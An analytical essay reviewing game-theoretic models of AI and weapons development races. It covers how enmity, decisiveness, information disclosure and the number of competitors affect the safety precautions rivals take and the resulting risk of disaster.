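A race can have a high m, meaning that a small lead is likely to decide it, without having high stakes, and vice versa. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, such as a next-generation fighter jet, because states know how to turn resources into results. But they don't expect states to take great risks for a new jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race is only slightly worse than winning it. Research into a technology that might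 transform warfare may offer an enormous prize, but when nobody knows how to build the technology, a small lead doesn't guarantee winning.

In the race models, the size of the prize enters through enmity, which can be high because the two states are hostile or because the technology would shift a great deal of power. When two states know they are evenly matched, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and m is higher when a smaller lead can win the race. If m is 10 and e is 0.2, or m is 2 and e is 1, both states choose total safety. If m is 10 and e is 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. Severe danger therefore requires both a race that a small lead can win and a prize that a state can't bear to lose.

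*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses separate parameters for technological uncertainty, σ, and the size of the winner's advantage, W, in a contest between two countries that choose between racing to build superintelligence and accepting a moratorium. σ works in the opposite direction to m: as it approaches zero, the smallest lead becomes a sure win. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely. A country that races against one that pauses gets a boost of (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level it keeps. The paper sets s at 0.85, which gives a boost of 1.5 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.15 when σ is 1. The boost doesn't depend on W, so a larger prize makes a country want to win more without making its cuts to safety any more effective.

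Political statements about AI tend to focus on the prize for winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Even if he is right, skipping a month of testing may not decide who leads. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn policymakers to be clear about how much they would gain by cutting corners, because exaggerated claims that progress will be rapid and certain can make a race more dangerous than it needs to be. What a state believes about m affects its choices, even if the belief is false.

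### Whether to share or conceal

The results seem to imply that developers should reveal their capabilities when m is low, so that distant rivals can stop competing, and conceal them when m is high, so that close rivals don't find out how close they are. Emery and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion for AI, and say that hiding performance would reduce risk if scaling up known methods turned out to be enough.

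But m can change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it rose during the development of the atomic bomb, as estimates of the material needed became more precise. If m rises, openness would be the better policy early in the race and secrecy later, but by then rivals would already have learned much from the open period. A state can't withdraw information it has published about its capabilities, although that information goes out of date.

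States also have reasons to reveal or hide what they can do. The model assigns them a level of knowledge, and the authors suggest extending it to let states choose what to disclose. A leader would like its rival to believe that it cannot catch up, and so would a state that is only pretending to lead. The authors cite the Soviet Union's exaggerated claims about its missiles, after which the United States built up its own. A laggard therefore needs a way to check a rival's claims before it can safely stop competing. The authors also suggest identifying laggards and offering them access to the technology or other compensation for staying out of the race.

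Secrecy can also make cooperation harder, a disadvantage that a single race doesn't show. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can hinder the trust rivals need to agree on limits. In the repeated race of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm whose newest capabilities stay hidden for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an agreement to slow down.

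## How does enmity between rivals change the risk they accept?

In the race models, enmity (e) is the payoff gap between winning and losing, as a share of the gap between winning and disaster. It is the positional part of the payoff because it is the only part that depends on who comes first.

In the earlier example of two states, enmity was 0.75. In general, enmity is e = 2r/(a + r), where a is the absolute benefit and r is the value of superiority. If superiority were worth 5 points instead of 30, enmity would be 0.18. Enmity reaches 1 when superiority is worth as much as the absolute benefit, because the loser then ends up with nothing.

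Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. If it were losing, such a team would gain by skipping all precautions to win, because it would prefer even certain disaster to defeat. Stafford and colleagues also exclude enmity this high, because the leaders of two rival states might each prefer the other's global hegemony to the annihilation of both countries.

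That argument is convincing when the disaster is annihilation but weaker when a country could survive it. If a disaster left each of the two states with 10 points instead of 0, their enmity would rise from 0.75 to 0.86, although neither would dislike the other any more. A government that expects to lose a city in an accident and its independence in a defeat has an enmity above 1.

### Halving enmity

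Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the risk, but the size of the reduction depends on what the teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.5:

| Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **0.75** | 0% | 43% | 42% |
| **0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
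| **0.25** | 0% | 23% | 16% |
| **0.1** | 0% | 18% | 7% |

When teams have no information about capabilities, their safety level is μ/(en), so halving enmity doubles it, up to the maximum of 1. With public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so it also doubles, up to the same maximum. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader reaches total safety with a lead of 0.5 instead of 1, which happens in four out of nine races instead of one out of nine.

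With private information, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises it by only a third. This is why the last two columns reverse order at an enmity of about 0.85. A fairly strong team that took every precaution would lose to weaker teams that take hardly any. Even if it barely minds losing, it has a reason to keep a reckless team from winning, and it can do so only by cutting its own safety. As enmity approaches zero, the risk in this example approaches 15 per cent with private information and zero with public information.

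That floor depends on the higher score always winning. If luck plays any part, the private-information formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues gives total safety once enmity is low enough.

Reducing enmity between bitter rivals may do little to lower the risk at first. Two evenly matched states that know each other's capability keep a safety level of 2/(me), where m is the decisiveness of the race and e is their enmity. If m is 10, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 80 to 60 per cent, and halving it again lowers the risk to 20 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. The risk nears its peak while enmity is still low if the race is decisive or if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, and it rises fastest when both conditions hold.

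### Where enmity comes from

Race models take enmity as given, though part of it is existing rivalry. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also cite the claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight, so rivalry can't fully explain the risks.

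Political scientists have argued for decades about a closely related question. Neoliberal institutionalism assumes that states care mainly about what they gain themselves, while structural realism assumes that they care about gaining more than others do. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to argue that the difference lies in the constraints states face and that their preferences need not differ.

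A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), explains the idea by comparison with economics. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it is a monopoly or has a thousand competitors, and that it behaves differently in the two cases because the market is different.

Even a state that cares only about its own welfare has to watch its relative position if a rival could attack it, because the rival may later turn its gains into weapons. If an attack is out of the question, the state can ignore how it compares. On this view, enmity results from a state's security situation, and governments can reduce it without becoming friends. For example, a country that is sure it could retaliate against any attack has less to fear from falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more cooperative methods, including building trust,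 sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco calls Powell's model constructive but says it ignores other important reasons for states to care about relative gains. Prestige is a plausible one, and it would create some enmity even between states that never expect to fight.

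The blog post builds on work by the political scientists Powell and R. Harrison Wagner. It argues that anything states consider worth fighting over can be divided, and that a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, so all gains are relative. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that India had wanted to move, so India got less than it wanted regardless of any goodwill that followed.

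Emery-Xu and colleagues reject the comparison between a technology race and dividing a pie because the winner may gain a sudden and very large advantage. A disaster also can't be divided so that one side's loss becomes the other's gain.

### When states can wait

Stafford and colleagues let rivals postpone building the technology until it is safer, which the models so far do not allow. Two states each have a level of technical knowledge, 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy either the most capable version it knows how to build or a cautious version, one level below, that it understands better. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

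A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. More capable versions are more likely to win. The chance of disaster depends on how close the version is to the limit of the state's knowledge. It is δ₀ for the most capable version the state can build and a smaller δ₁ for a version one level below. If both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version gets the first chance, and a coin toss decides which goes first if they are equally capable. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risking disaster.

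Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1, which is the earlier scale with 1 subtracted from each payoff. Waiting makes a state's technology safer, but the rival may win in the meantime.

Raising enmity in the model increases the risk or leaves it unchanged, whereas most other quantities can push the risk in either direction. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so their figures are for the best case. Real rivals could end up with more risk, especially when their incentives to cut corners are moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to do so, as in a trust dilemma. The full text, from November 2022, is labelled "preliminary", and no journal version appears to exist, so some caution about the details is sensible.

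### The laggard's gamble

A short calculation shows who deploys early. Let p be the chance that a deployment settles the race, by victory or by disaster, and δ the chance that it causes a disaster. Let L be the loss a state expects if it waits. A victory saves it L, and a disaster makes it worse off by 1 − L. The expected gain from deploying is

(p − δ)L − δ(1 − L) = pL − δ,

so a state whose rival is waiting should deploy when pL is greater than δ.

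If two tied states both wait, they are equally likely to win, so L is e/2. A tied state can use the cautious version, so it deploys when pe is greater than 2δ₁. Stafford and colleagues prove that below this boundary, under the conditions they examine, both states wait until one masters the technology, and the race carries no risk.

A laggard expects to lose nearly e by waiting, because the leader will probably win, so it has more reason to gamble than a tied state. Its gamble is also more dangerous. It knows less, so it has to use its most capable version to match the performance of the leader's cautious one, and the chance of disaster is δ₀.

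Suppose that p is 14 per cent, δ₁ is 1 per cent, δ₀ is 11 per cent, and a state has a 1 per cent chance of learning more in each period. Stafford and colleagues use the same values, except for p. Each time the laggard deploys, it has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With enmity at 0.9, it deploys anyway, because waiting is almost as bad for it as a disaster. Solving the model gives an overall risk of 41 per cent while the laggard is behind and 7 per cent if it catches up.

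When enmity is 0.7, the laggard waits. The risk is then about 7 per cent whether the states are tied or one is ahead, though it is slightly higher when they are tied.

Having a clear leader reduces risk more when knowledge grows quickly. In another example, enmity is 0.3, states have a 25 per cent chance of learning more in each period, and the most capable version has a 25 per cent chance of disaster. A leader and laggard both wait, and the leader masters the technology before the laggard catches up in four races out of seven. The overall risk of disaster is 4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for tied states, which deploy cautious versions.

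A weak laggard also waits, even if its enmity is high. If p is no greater than δ₀, its version can only fail or cause a disaster, so it has no chance of winning by deploying early.

In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a wider capability gap always makes the race safer. A laggard's lack of capability doesn't make its technology more dangerous in that model, and its system never runs if it loses. Which model fits better depends on whether a state that is behind could deploy something dangerous before the leader finishes.

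Stafford and colleagues say other countries could reduce the danger by helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think lowering enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model of a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

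### How safer technology can increase the risk

In this model, making a dangerous technology safer reduces the chance that each deployment ends in disaster, but states that were waiting or using cautious versions may decide that the most capable version is now worth the risk. Economists call this response risk compensation, and it can outweigh the safety improvement.

Stafford and colleagues demonstrate this with a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. The cautious version has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and they vary the danger of the most capable version. Solving the model with their settings gives these overall risks:

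| Chance of disaster from the most capable version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **35%** | 4% | 8% |
| **25%** | 4% | 27% |
| **19%** | 10% | 20% |
| **16%** | 17% | 17% |
| **10%** | 11% | 11% |

When enmity is 0.3 and the most capable version has a 25 per cent chance of causing disaster, neither state uses it. If researchers reduce that chance to 16 per cent, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall risk more than quadruples. Even if they reduce it to 10 per cent, the overall risk is almost three times what it was before the research.

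With enmity at 0.6, the states are already using their most capable versions when the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent cuts the overall risk from 27 to 11 per cent. Safety research is therefore more likely to help bitter rivals, who accept the danger anyway, than moderate ones, who may be holding back because the technology is dangerous. Bitter rivals can still respond to safer technology by using more capable versions, as they do here when the chance of disaster falls from 35 to 25 per cent.

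Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2022 that the major powers had not fielded these weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial safety improvements might persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until those results would substantially reduce the danger. Researchers could also focus on making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the most capable one.

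The second suggestion can backfire too. Suppose two tied states have an enmity of 0.5, and the cautious version has a 14 per cent chance of settling the race each time a state deploys it. By the rule above, they deploy it if its chance of disaster is below 3.5 per cent. At 4 per cent, both wait and there is no risk. At 3 per cent, both deploy it repeatedly until the race is settled or a disaster occurs, and with the other settings from the laggard example the overall risk is 20 per cent. If their enmity were 0.7, they would deploy it at either level, and lowering its chance of disaster from 4 to 3 per cent would reduce the overall risk from 27 to 20 per cent.

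In the basic race model, making precautions less burdensome always helps, because the teams are already committed to racing and safer technology can't tempt them to start.

### Rivals who differ

Armstrong and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Emery-Xu and colleagues all assume that rivals feel equal enmity toward each other. A government may well fear its rival's victory more than the rival fears losing, and Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement.

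Their model is easy to solve for two teams that know nothing about capabilities. With a capability range of 1.5 and enmities of 1 and 0.5, the more hostile team chooses a safety level of 0.90 and the other stays at total safety. The risk of disaster is about 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if both had an enmity of 1. If the friendlier team's enmity is 0.8 instead, it also cuts safety, to 0.89. Against a team with the same enmity as its own, it would choose 0.94.

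Emery-Xu and colleagues instead vary how much each state loses in a disaster. They assume that democracies lose more than autocracies, citing research that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. They prove that the race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the average loss from a disaster rises. They also find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting.

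A state that minds disaster less behaves like one with higher enmity. If its enmity is 0.5 and a disaster would leave it with half the value of a victory, then losing is as bad for it as a disaster, and it races as though its enmity were 1. The unequal race above therefore also describes a race between an autocracy with these preferences and a democracy with an enmity of 0.5.

The link between regime type and caution is an assumption of the model, and democracies don't always behave as it implies. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. He kept the decision secret, so it improved America's chances of winning a war without helping to deter one.

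## Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Adding teams raises the risk both when nobody knows anyone's capability and when everybody knows everyone's. In the worked example, where enmity is 1 and capabilities run from 0 to 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 25 to 70 per cent when nobody knows anyone's capability.

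When more teams compete, each bears less of the danger it creates, because cutting safety hurts a team only in the races it would have won anyway. Those are half of all races with two teams and a fifth with five, while the benefit of cutting safety stays the same.

With public information, five teams fill the same capability range more densely than two, so the leader's average lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and it has less room to be careful. The model's formulas give these risks for two settings:

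| Teams | μ = 1.5, e = 1, nobody knows anything | μ = 1.5, e = 1, private information | μ = 1.5, e = 1, public information | μ = 5, e = 0.5, private information | μ = 5, e = 0.5, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25% | 50% | 52% | 3.0% | 10% |
| **3** | 50% | 63% | 63% | 1.6% | 14% |
| **5** | 70% | 75% | 75% | 1.3% | 22% |
| **10** | 85% | 86% | 86% | 17% | 38% |

When μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, teams that know nothing choose total safety in all four rows.

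### When an extra team makes the race safer

The exception is the fifth column (private information, a wide capability range and moderate enmity), where going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent.

A team takes full safety precautions only if its capability reaches en − e + 1, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. Each team therefore has more reason to cut safety in the larger field, but the race is dangerous only if the winner is below the threshold. This happens in 9 per cent of races with two teams and 7.8 per cent with five. When all five teams are below the threshold, the most capable one also tends to be close to it, so it gives up little safety. In a dangerous race, the average risk is one in three with two teams and one in six with five.

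In this example the risk is lowest with four teams. Each new team raises the bar by another half point, and with eight teams the risk is 4.8 per cent, above the level for two. With nine teams the bar reaches 5, and every possible team cuts safety.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most useful step. Splitting a team could help only in unusual conditions, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

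With public information, it also matters which teams merge. If the two best of five teams combine, the leader's nearest rival becomes the team that used to be third. In the worked example, that doubles the average lead from 0.25 to 0.5, even if the merged team is no more capable than the stronger of the two. A merger of the two weakest teams doesn't change the lead, because neither was the leader's nearest rival.

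### When every competitor's system runs

The 2013 result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) instead assumes that every competitor ends up with a working system, and finds that adding competitors can make each one more careful.

In his model, each of N players decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and raise the player's chance of winning, but they also bring it closer to a danger threshold that nobody knows in advance. If the least restricted technology crosses the threshold, everyone suffers the disaster.

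A player who loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's makes the disaster more likely no matter who would have won, so it can't leave most of the danger to its rivals. The benefit of loosening them shrinks as the number of players grows, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide the winner. With N players, the benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

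Polborn's abstract presents this as a general result, but his analysis supports it only when the prize is small compared with the disaster. He counts a safe defeat as 0, a disaster as −1 and a victory as π. The pressure to loosen restrictions is then proportional to

(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)),

which is highest when N is near 1 + √(1 + π). Two players are the worst case only if π is less than 1. On the scale used here, enmity is π/(1 + π), so that means an enmity below 0.5. At an enmity of 0.75 the pressure peaks with three players, and at 0.96 with six. At the maximum of 1, every extra player adds to it.

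The effect of a new competitor also depends on how much it wants to win. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and only the player most eager to win determines which levels can last. A newcomer more eager than anyone already in the race can lead all of them to loosen restrictions, while a moderate one may ease the pressure slightly.

There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody accepts any restrictions, because a player who accepts them alone loses strength without making anyone safer. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which he treats as a natural one for the players to settle on. Settling on it seems easier for two governments than for ten.

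### Relative gains among many states

The analysis so far has held enmity fixed as the number of competitors grew. If enmity fell instead, the extra danger might disappear. In the no-information race, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as careful as two with an enmity of 1.

An argument from international relations gives a reason to expect something like this. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but argued that this concern matters less as the number of states grows.

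Suppose an agreement would give state A 2 points of strength and state B 3, and A cares only about how it compares with the average of the other states. With only two states, A loses a point relative to B and refuses. If there is a third state that gets nothing, the average of the others rises by 1.5, so A gains half a point and accepts. With six states, four of which get nothing, A gains 1.4 points. The more states there are, the less B's gain raises the average, and both A and B pull ahead of the rest.

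A pact to slow down benefits the teams outside it, because the partners fall behind them. In the worked example with five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has an expected payoff of 0.060. If two of them agree to raise their level to 0.4 and the other three stay at 0.3, the partners' payoffs rise to 0.062, since their victories are safer, but the outsiders' payoffs rise to 0.069. A state that cared mainly about its relative position would therefore prefer to stay outside the pact.

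Snidal's reasoning fits agreements that don't slow the partners down, such as sharing techniques that make systems safer at no cost in speed.

It is also doubtful that a state would mind a rival's victory less because other states had lost too. If the prize is modest, a losing state may take some comfort in being level with most of the world. If the winner can dominate everyone, the other losers offer no protection, and enmity stays high no matter how many there are. Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments about relative gains (Grieco and colleagues). Where only two states have a realistic chance of winning, Snidal's result for two states is the relevant one.

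### Teams that copy what works

The models above assume that each team works out its best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams try a strategy and tend to copy others that are doing better.

A race in their model has W steps. At each step a team plays SAFE, which costs it something, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward v times as fast. Teams share a small income at each step in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A team that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and a team that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk. In the basic version, only the team that took the risk suffers this loss. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing for that step.

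Some teams always play safe and some never do. Others start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous step.

When the race is short, the prize outweighs the income earned along the way. Two unsafe teams reach the prize v times as fast as two safe teams, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. The two teams are therefore collectively better off being safe if (1 − p)v < 1, or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/v.

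Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk to spread. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe team and half of it from another unsafe one. If a team is equally likely to meet either type, safety does better only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

For n teams, the 3 becomes n multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The threshold rises because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from everyone else, and a larger field is more likely to contain one. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are:

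| Teams | Safety is better for all the teams if p is above | Safe behaviour spreads if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| **3** | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| **5** | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| **10** | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Between the two thresholds, the teams would all do better if they were all safe, but they become unsafe because they copy whichever teams are succeeding. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed in this range. In a short race, teams that start out safe and retaliate against unsafe rivals fare no better, because the rival is already ahead by the time they respond.

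Safe behaviour survives more easily in a long race, because most of the money comes from the steps along the way and a setback destroys a long stream of income. With p at 0.6, unsafe teams take over when the race is short, and the two kinds of cautious team take over when it is long. In some cases, long races in the model make teams more cautious than is good for them.

In a long race, more teams make precautions harder to afford, because each team pays for its own while the market stays the same size. If the market is worth six times the cost of one team's precautions and nobody inspects, two teams are collectively better off being safe when p is above 0.33, and five teams when p is above 0.83.

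There is some reason to doubt the claim that recklessness can be better for everyone. It is based on payoffs per step, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast is worth 1.5 times as much. It also includes only the teams' payoffs, and people outside the race would judge a one-in-three chance of disaster differently.

In a supplement, Han and colleagues extend their model so that the setback also harms safe rivals. This doesn't change the thresholds for a short race, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. In the other models' terms, the safe team's enmity is close to 1, so the calculation can't show how less hostile rivals would respond to a shared danger.

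Real competitors race against some rivals more than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* models the same race on a network in which each team competes only with its neighbours. If every team has the same number of neighbours, whether four or eight, the results barely change.

When a few teams have many connections and most have only a couple, unsafe behaviour becomes less common in nearly all settings, in both short and long races. It is less common still where a team's neighbours tend to be connected to each other. A plausible reason is that well-connected teams take part in more races, so others see and copy their success. This suggests that regulators could influence the whole population by targeting a small minority. However, the simulations contain between 100 and 1,024 teams. The race to build the most advanced AI has far fewer, which leaves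 little room for this kind of network.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that spends half its computing power on capability research finishes in 18 months.

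A laboratory that slows down by halving its research share to 25 per cent finishes only about four months later, because computing power doubles every six months, so the laboratory has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

The model includes two sources of hazard: using a system of a given capability, which adds risk every month, and training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay therefore gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems. In the main scenario, the benefit of delay outweighs the added exposure.

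If there is no disaster, each laboratory keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5.

Gan calculates when a laboratory would choose to finish a month later. With three laboratories, the delay lowers its expected payoff by about 0.25 per cent because money later is worth less than money now, and by another 2.5 per cent because its chance of winning the prize falls. The delay reduces only the danger from its own system, which is a third of the total. The laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster by 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, in relative terms. A rule that slows all three equally leaves their odds of winning unchanged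 and makes every system safer, so a month's delay is worthwhile once it raises that chance by 0.25 per cent.

This calculation separates two effects. The contest for the prize is a positional externality, and the danger that each laboratory imposes on the rest is an ordinary one. Gan removes them one at a time:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of disaster |
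|---|---|---|---|
| **Three laboratories race** | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **Each counts all the danger it creates, but the contest remains** | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| **No contest, but each counts only its share of the danger** | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **A common rule** | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The 37 months come from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Under a common rule, the chance of disaster falls to the 4.1 per cent given earlier only if every laboratory also raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent.

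Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between 75 and 5.8 per cent. If the laboratories already count all the danger they create, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. These two figures average 65 per cent. Removing the contest closes more of the gap when done first because each externality magnifies the other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed, including the prize.

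### How much of Gan's result is built in

The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of disaster come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they want to. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months under a common rule is a result.

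This weakens the claim that the contest explains most of the race. At the assumed speed, impatience and the laboratories' disregard for danger to others account for 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent. Gan attributes all the rest to the contest because the model includes no other causes. If laboratories were also racing out of scientific ambition, or because they thought the danger was small, the estimated effect of the contest would include the effect of those motives.

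The result depends heavily on beliefs about the danger. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of disaster instead of 75, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and the average over both orders falls to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, the laboratories would race at least as fast as he assumes even without a contest. He notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, although the figure for a full-speed race ought to be higher than a general one. A laboratory whose leaders privately believe the general figure would hurry even without a rival.

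The common rule is also more extreme than a 51-month delay sounds. Laboratories would use 0.06 per cent of their computing power for capability research for almost six years, while their total computing power grew by a factor of nearly 3,000. Investors are unlikely to pay for that growth. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, it can cut the chance of disaster only to 47 per cent.

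### More laboratories, and what slows them

With the prize and the strength of the contest held fixed, Gan finds that each added laboratory makes the others less willing to wait:

| Laboratories | Gain in safety needed to accept a month's delay | Share spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| **3** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
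| **4** | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| **5** | 12.5% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The 95 per cent is a maximum, because the other 5 per cent goes to safety. An extra laboratory gives each laboratory one more rival to take the prize from, and it also reduces the share of the danger that each one bears.

In these figures, a fourth laboratory adds no hazard of its own because Gan divides a fixed total among all the laboratories. Gan also tests a version where each laboratory adds its own hazard. In that version, the incentive to race peaks at three laboratories and then weakens, following the same curve as the pressure in Polborn's model at an enmity of 0.75. A laboratory is about as willing to wait in a field of five as in a field of two. Total risk still rises with every laboratory from one to five because more systems could go wrong.

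One laboratory acting alone does little to reduce the risk. If it cuts its capability research to the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone.

Spending more on safety helps more than that, but the laboratories offset some of the gain by speeding up. If all three raise their safety share to 25 per cent, they also move all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls to 54 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed, so in his model it can reduce the risk without slowing the race.

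Complete openness does slow the race. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same knowledge and finish together, so nobody can get a head start and the contest disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances all the systems at once, so the laboratory weighs the whole danger against its own small benefit from finishing sooner. It therefore prefers the same pace as the common rule.

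This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which rivals with equal capabilities take no precautions. But equal teams in that model can still get ahead by cutting safety, whereas in Gan's ideal case whatever a laboratory gains reaches its rivals immediately. Partial openness could combine the worst features of both, because laboratories that published old findings and kept new ones private would be closely matched and still able to pull ahead. Gan lists delayed releases and private research among the ways real publication falls short of the ideal, and also notes that foreign rivals can read what domestic laboratories publish. Governments competing over weapons are therefore unlikely to choose openness.

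### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Each new laboratory in Gan's model brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed pool of resources split among more firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous if it arrives.

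Polborn is a co-author of this paper, although his own model had implied that extra competitors could reduce recklessness. The papers address different questions. In his 2025 model, there is no budget to divide, and the loosest system alone determines the danger for everyone.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they expect a loss but race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

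The number of firms also determines whether giving them more resources makes them safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also lower the risk of disaster when there are few firms, because firms put enough of the increase into safety, but they raise the risk when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

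Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project as a competitor can improve matters in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, it could also encourage private firms to be more careful.

The 2013 model gives less support to such a project. If a third team that always takes every precaution joins the two in the worked example, it wins about 15 per cent of the time, and those wins are safe. But its rivals win less often, so each bears less of the danger from its own safety cuts, and both lower their safety from 0.75 to 0.64. The overall risk rises from 25 to 31 per cent, though a third team that behaved like the others would raise it to 50 per cent.

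## When does belief in a winner-take-all prize make racing rational?

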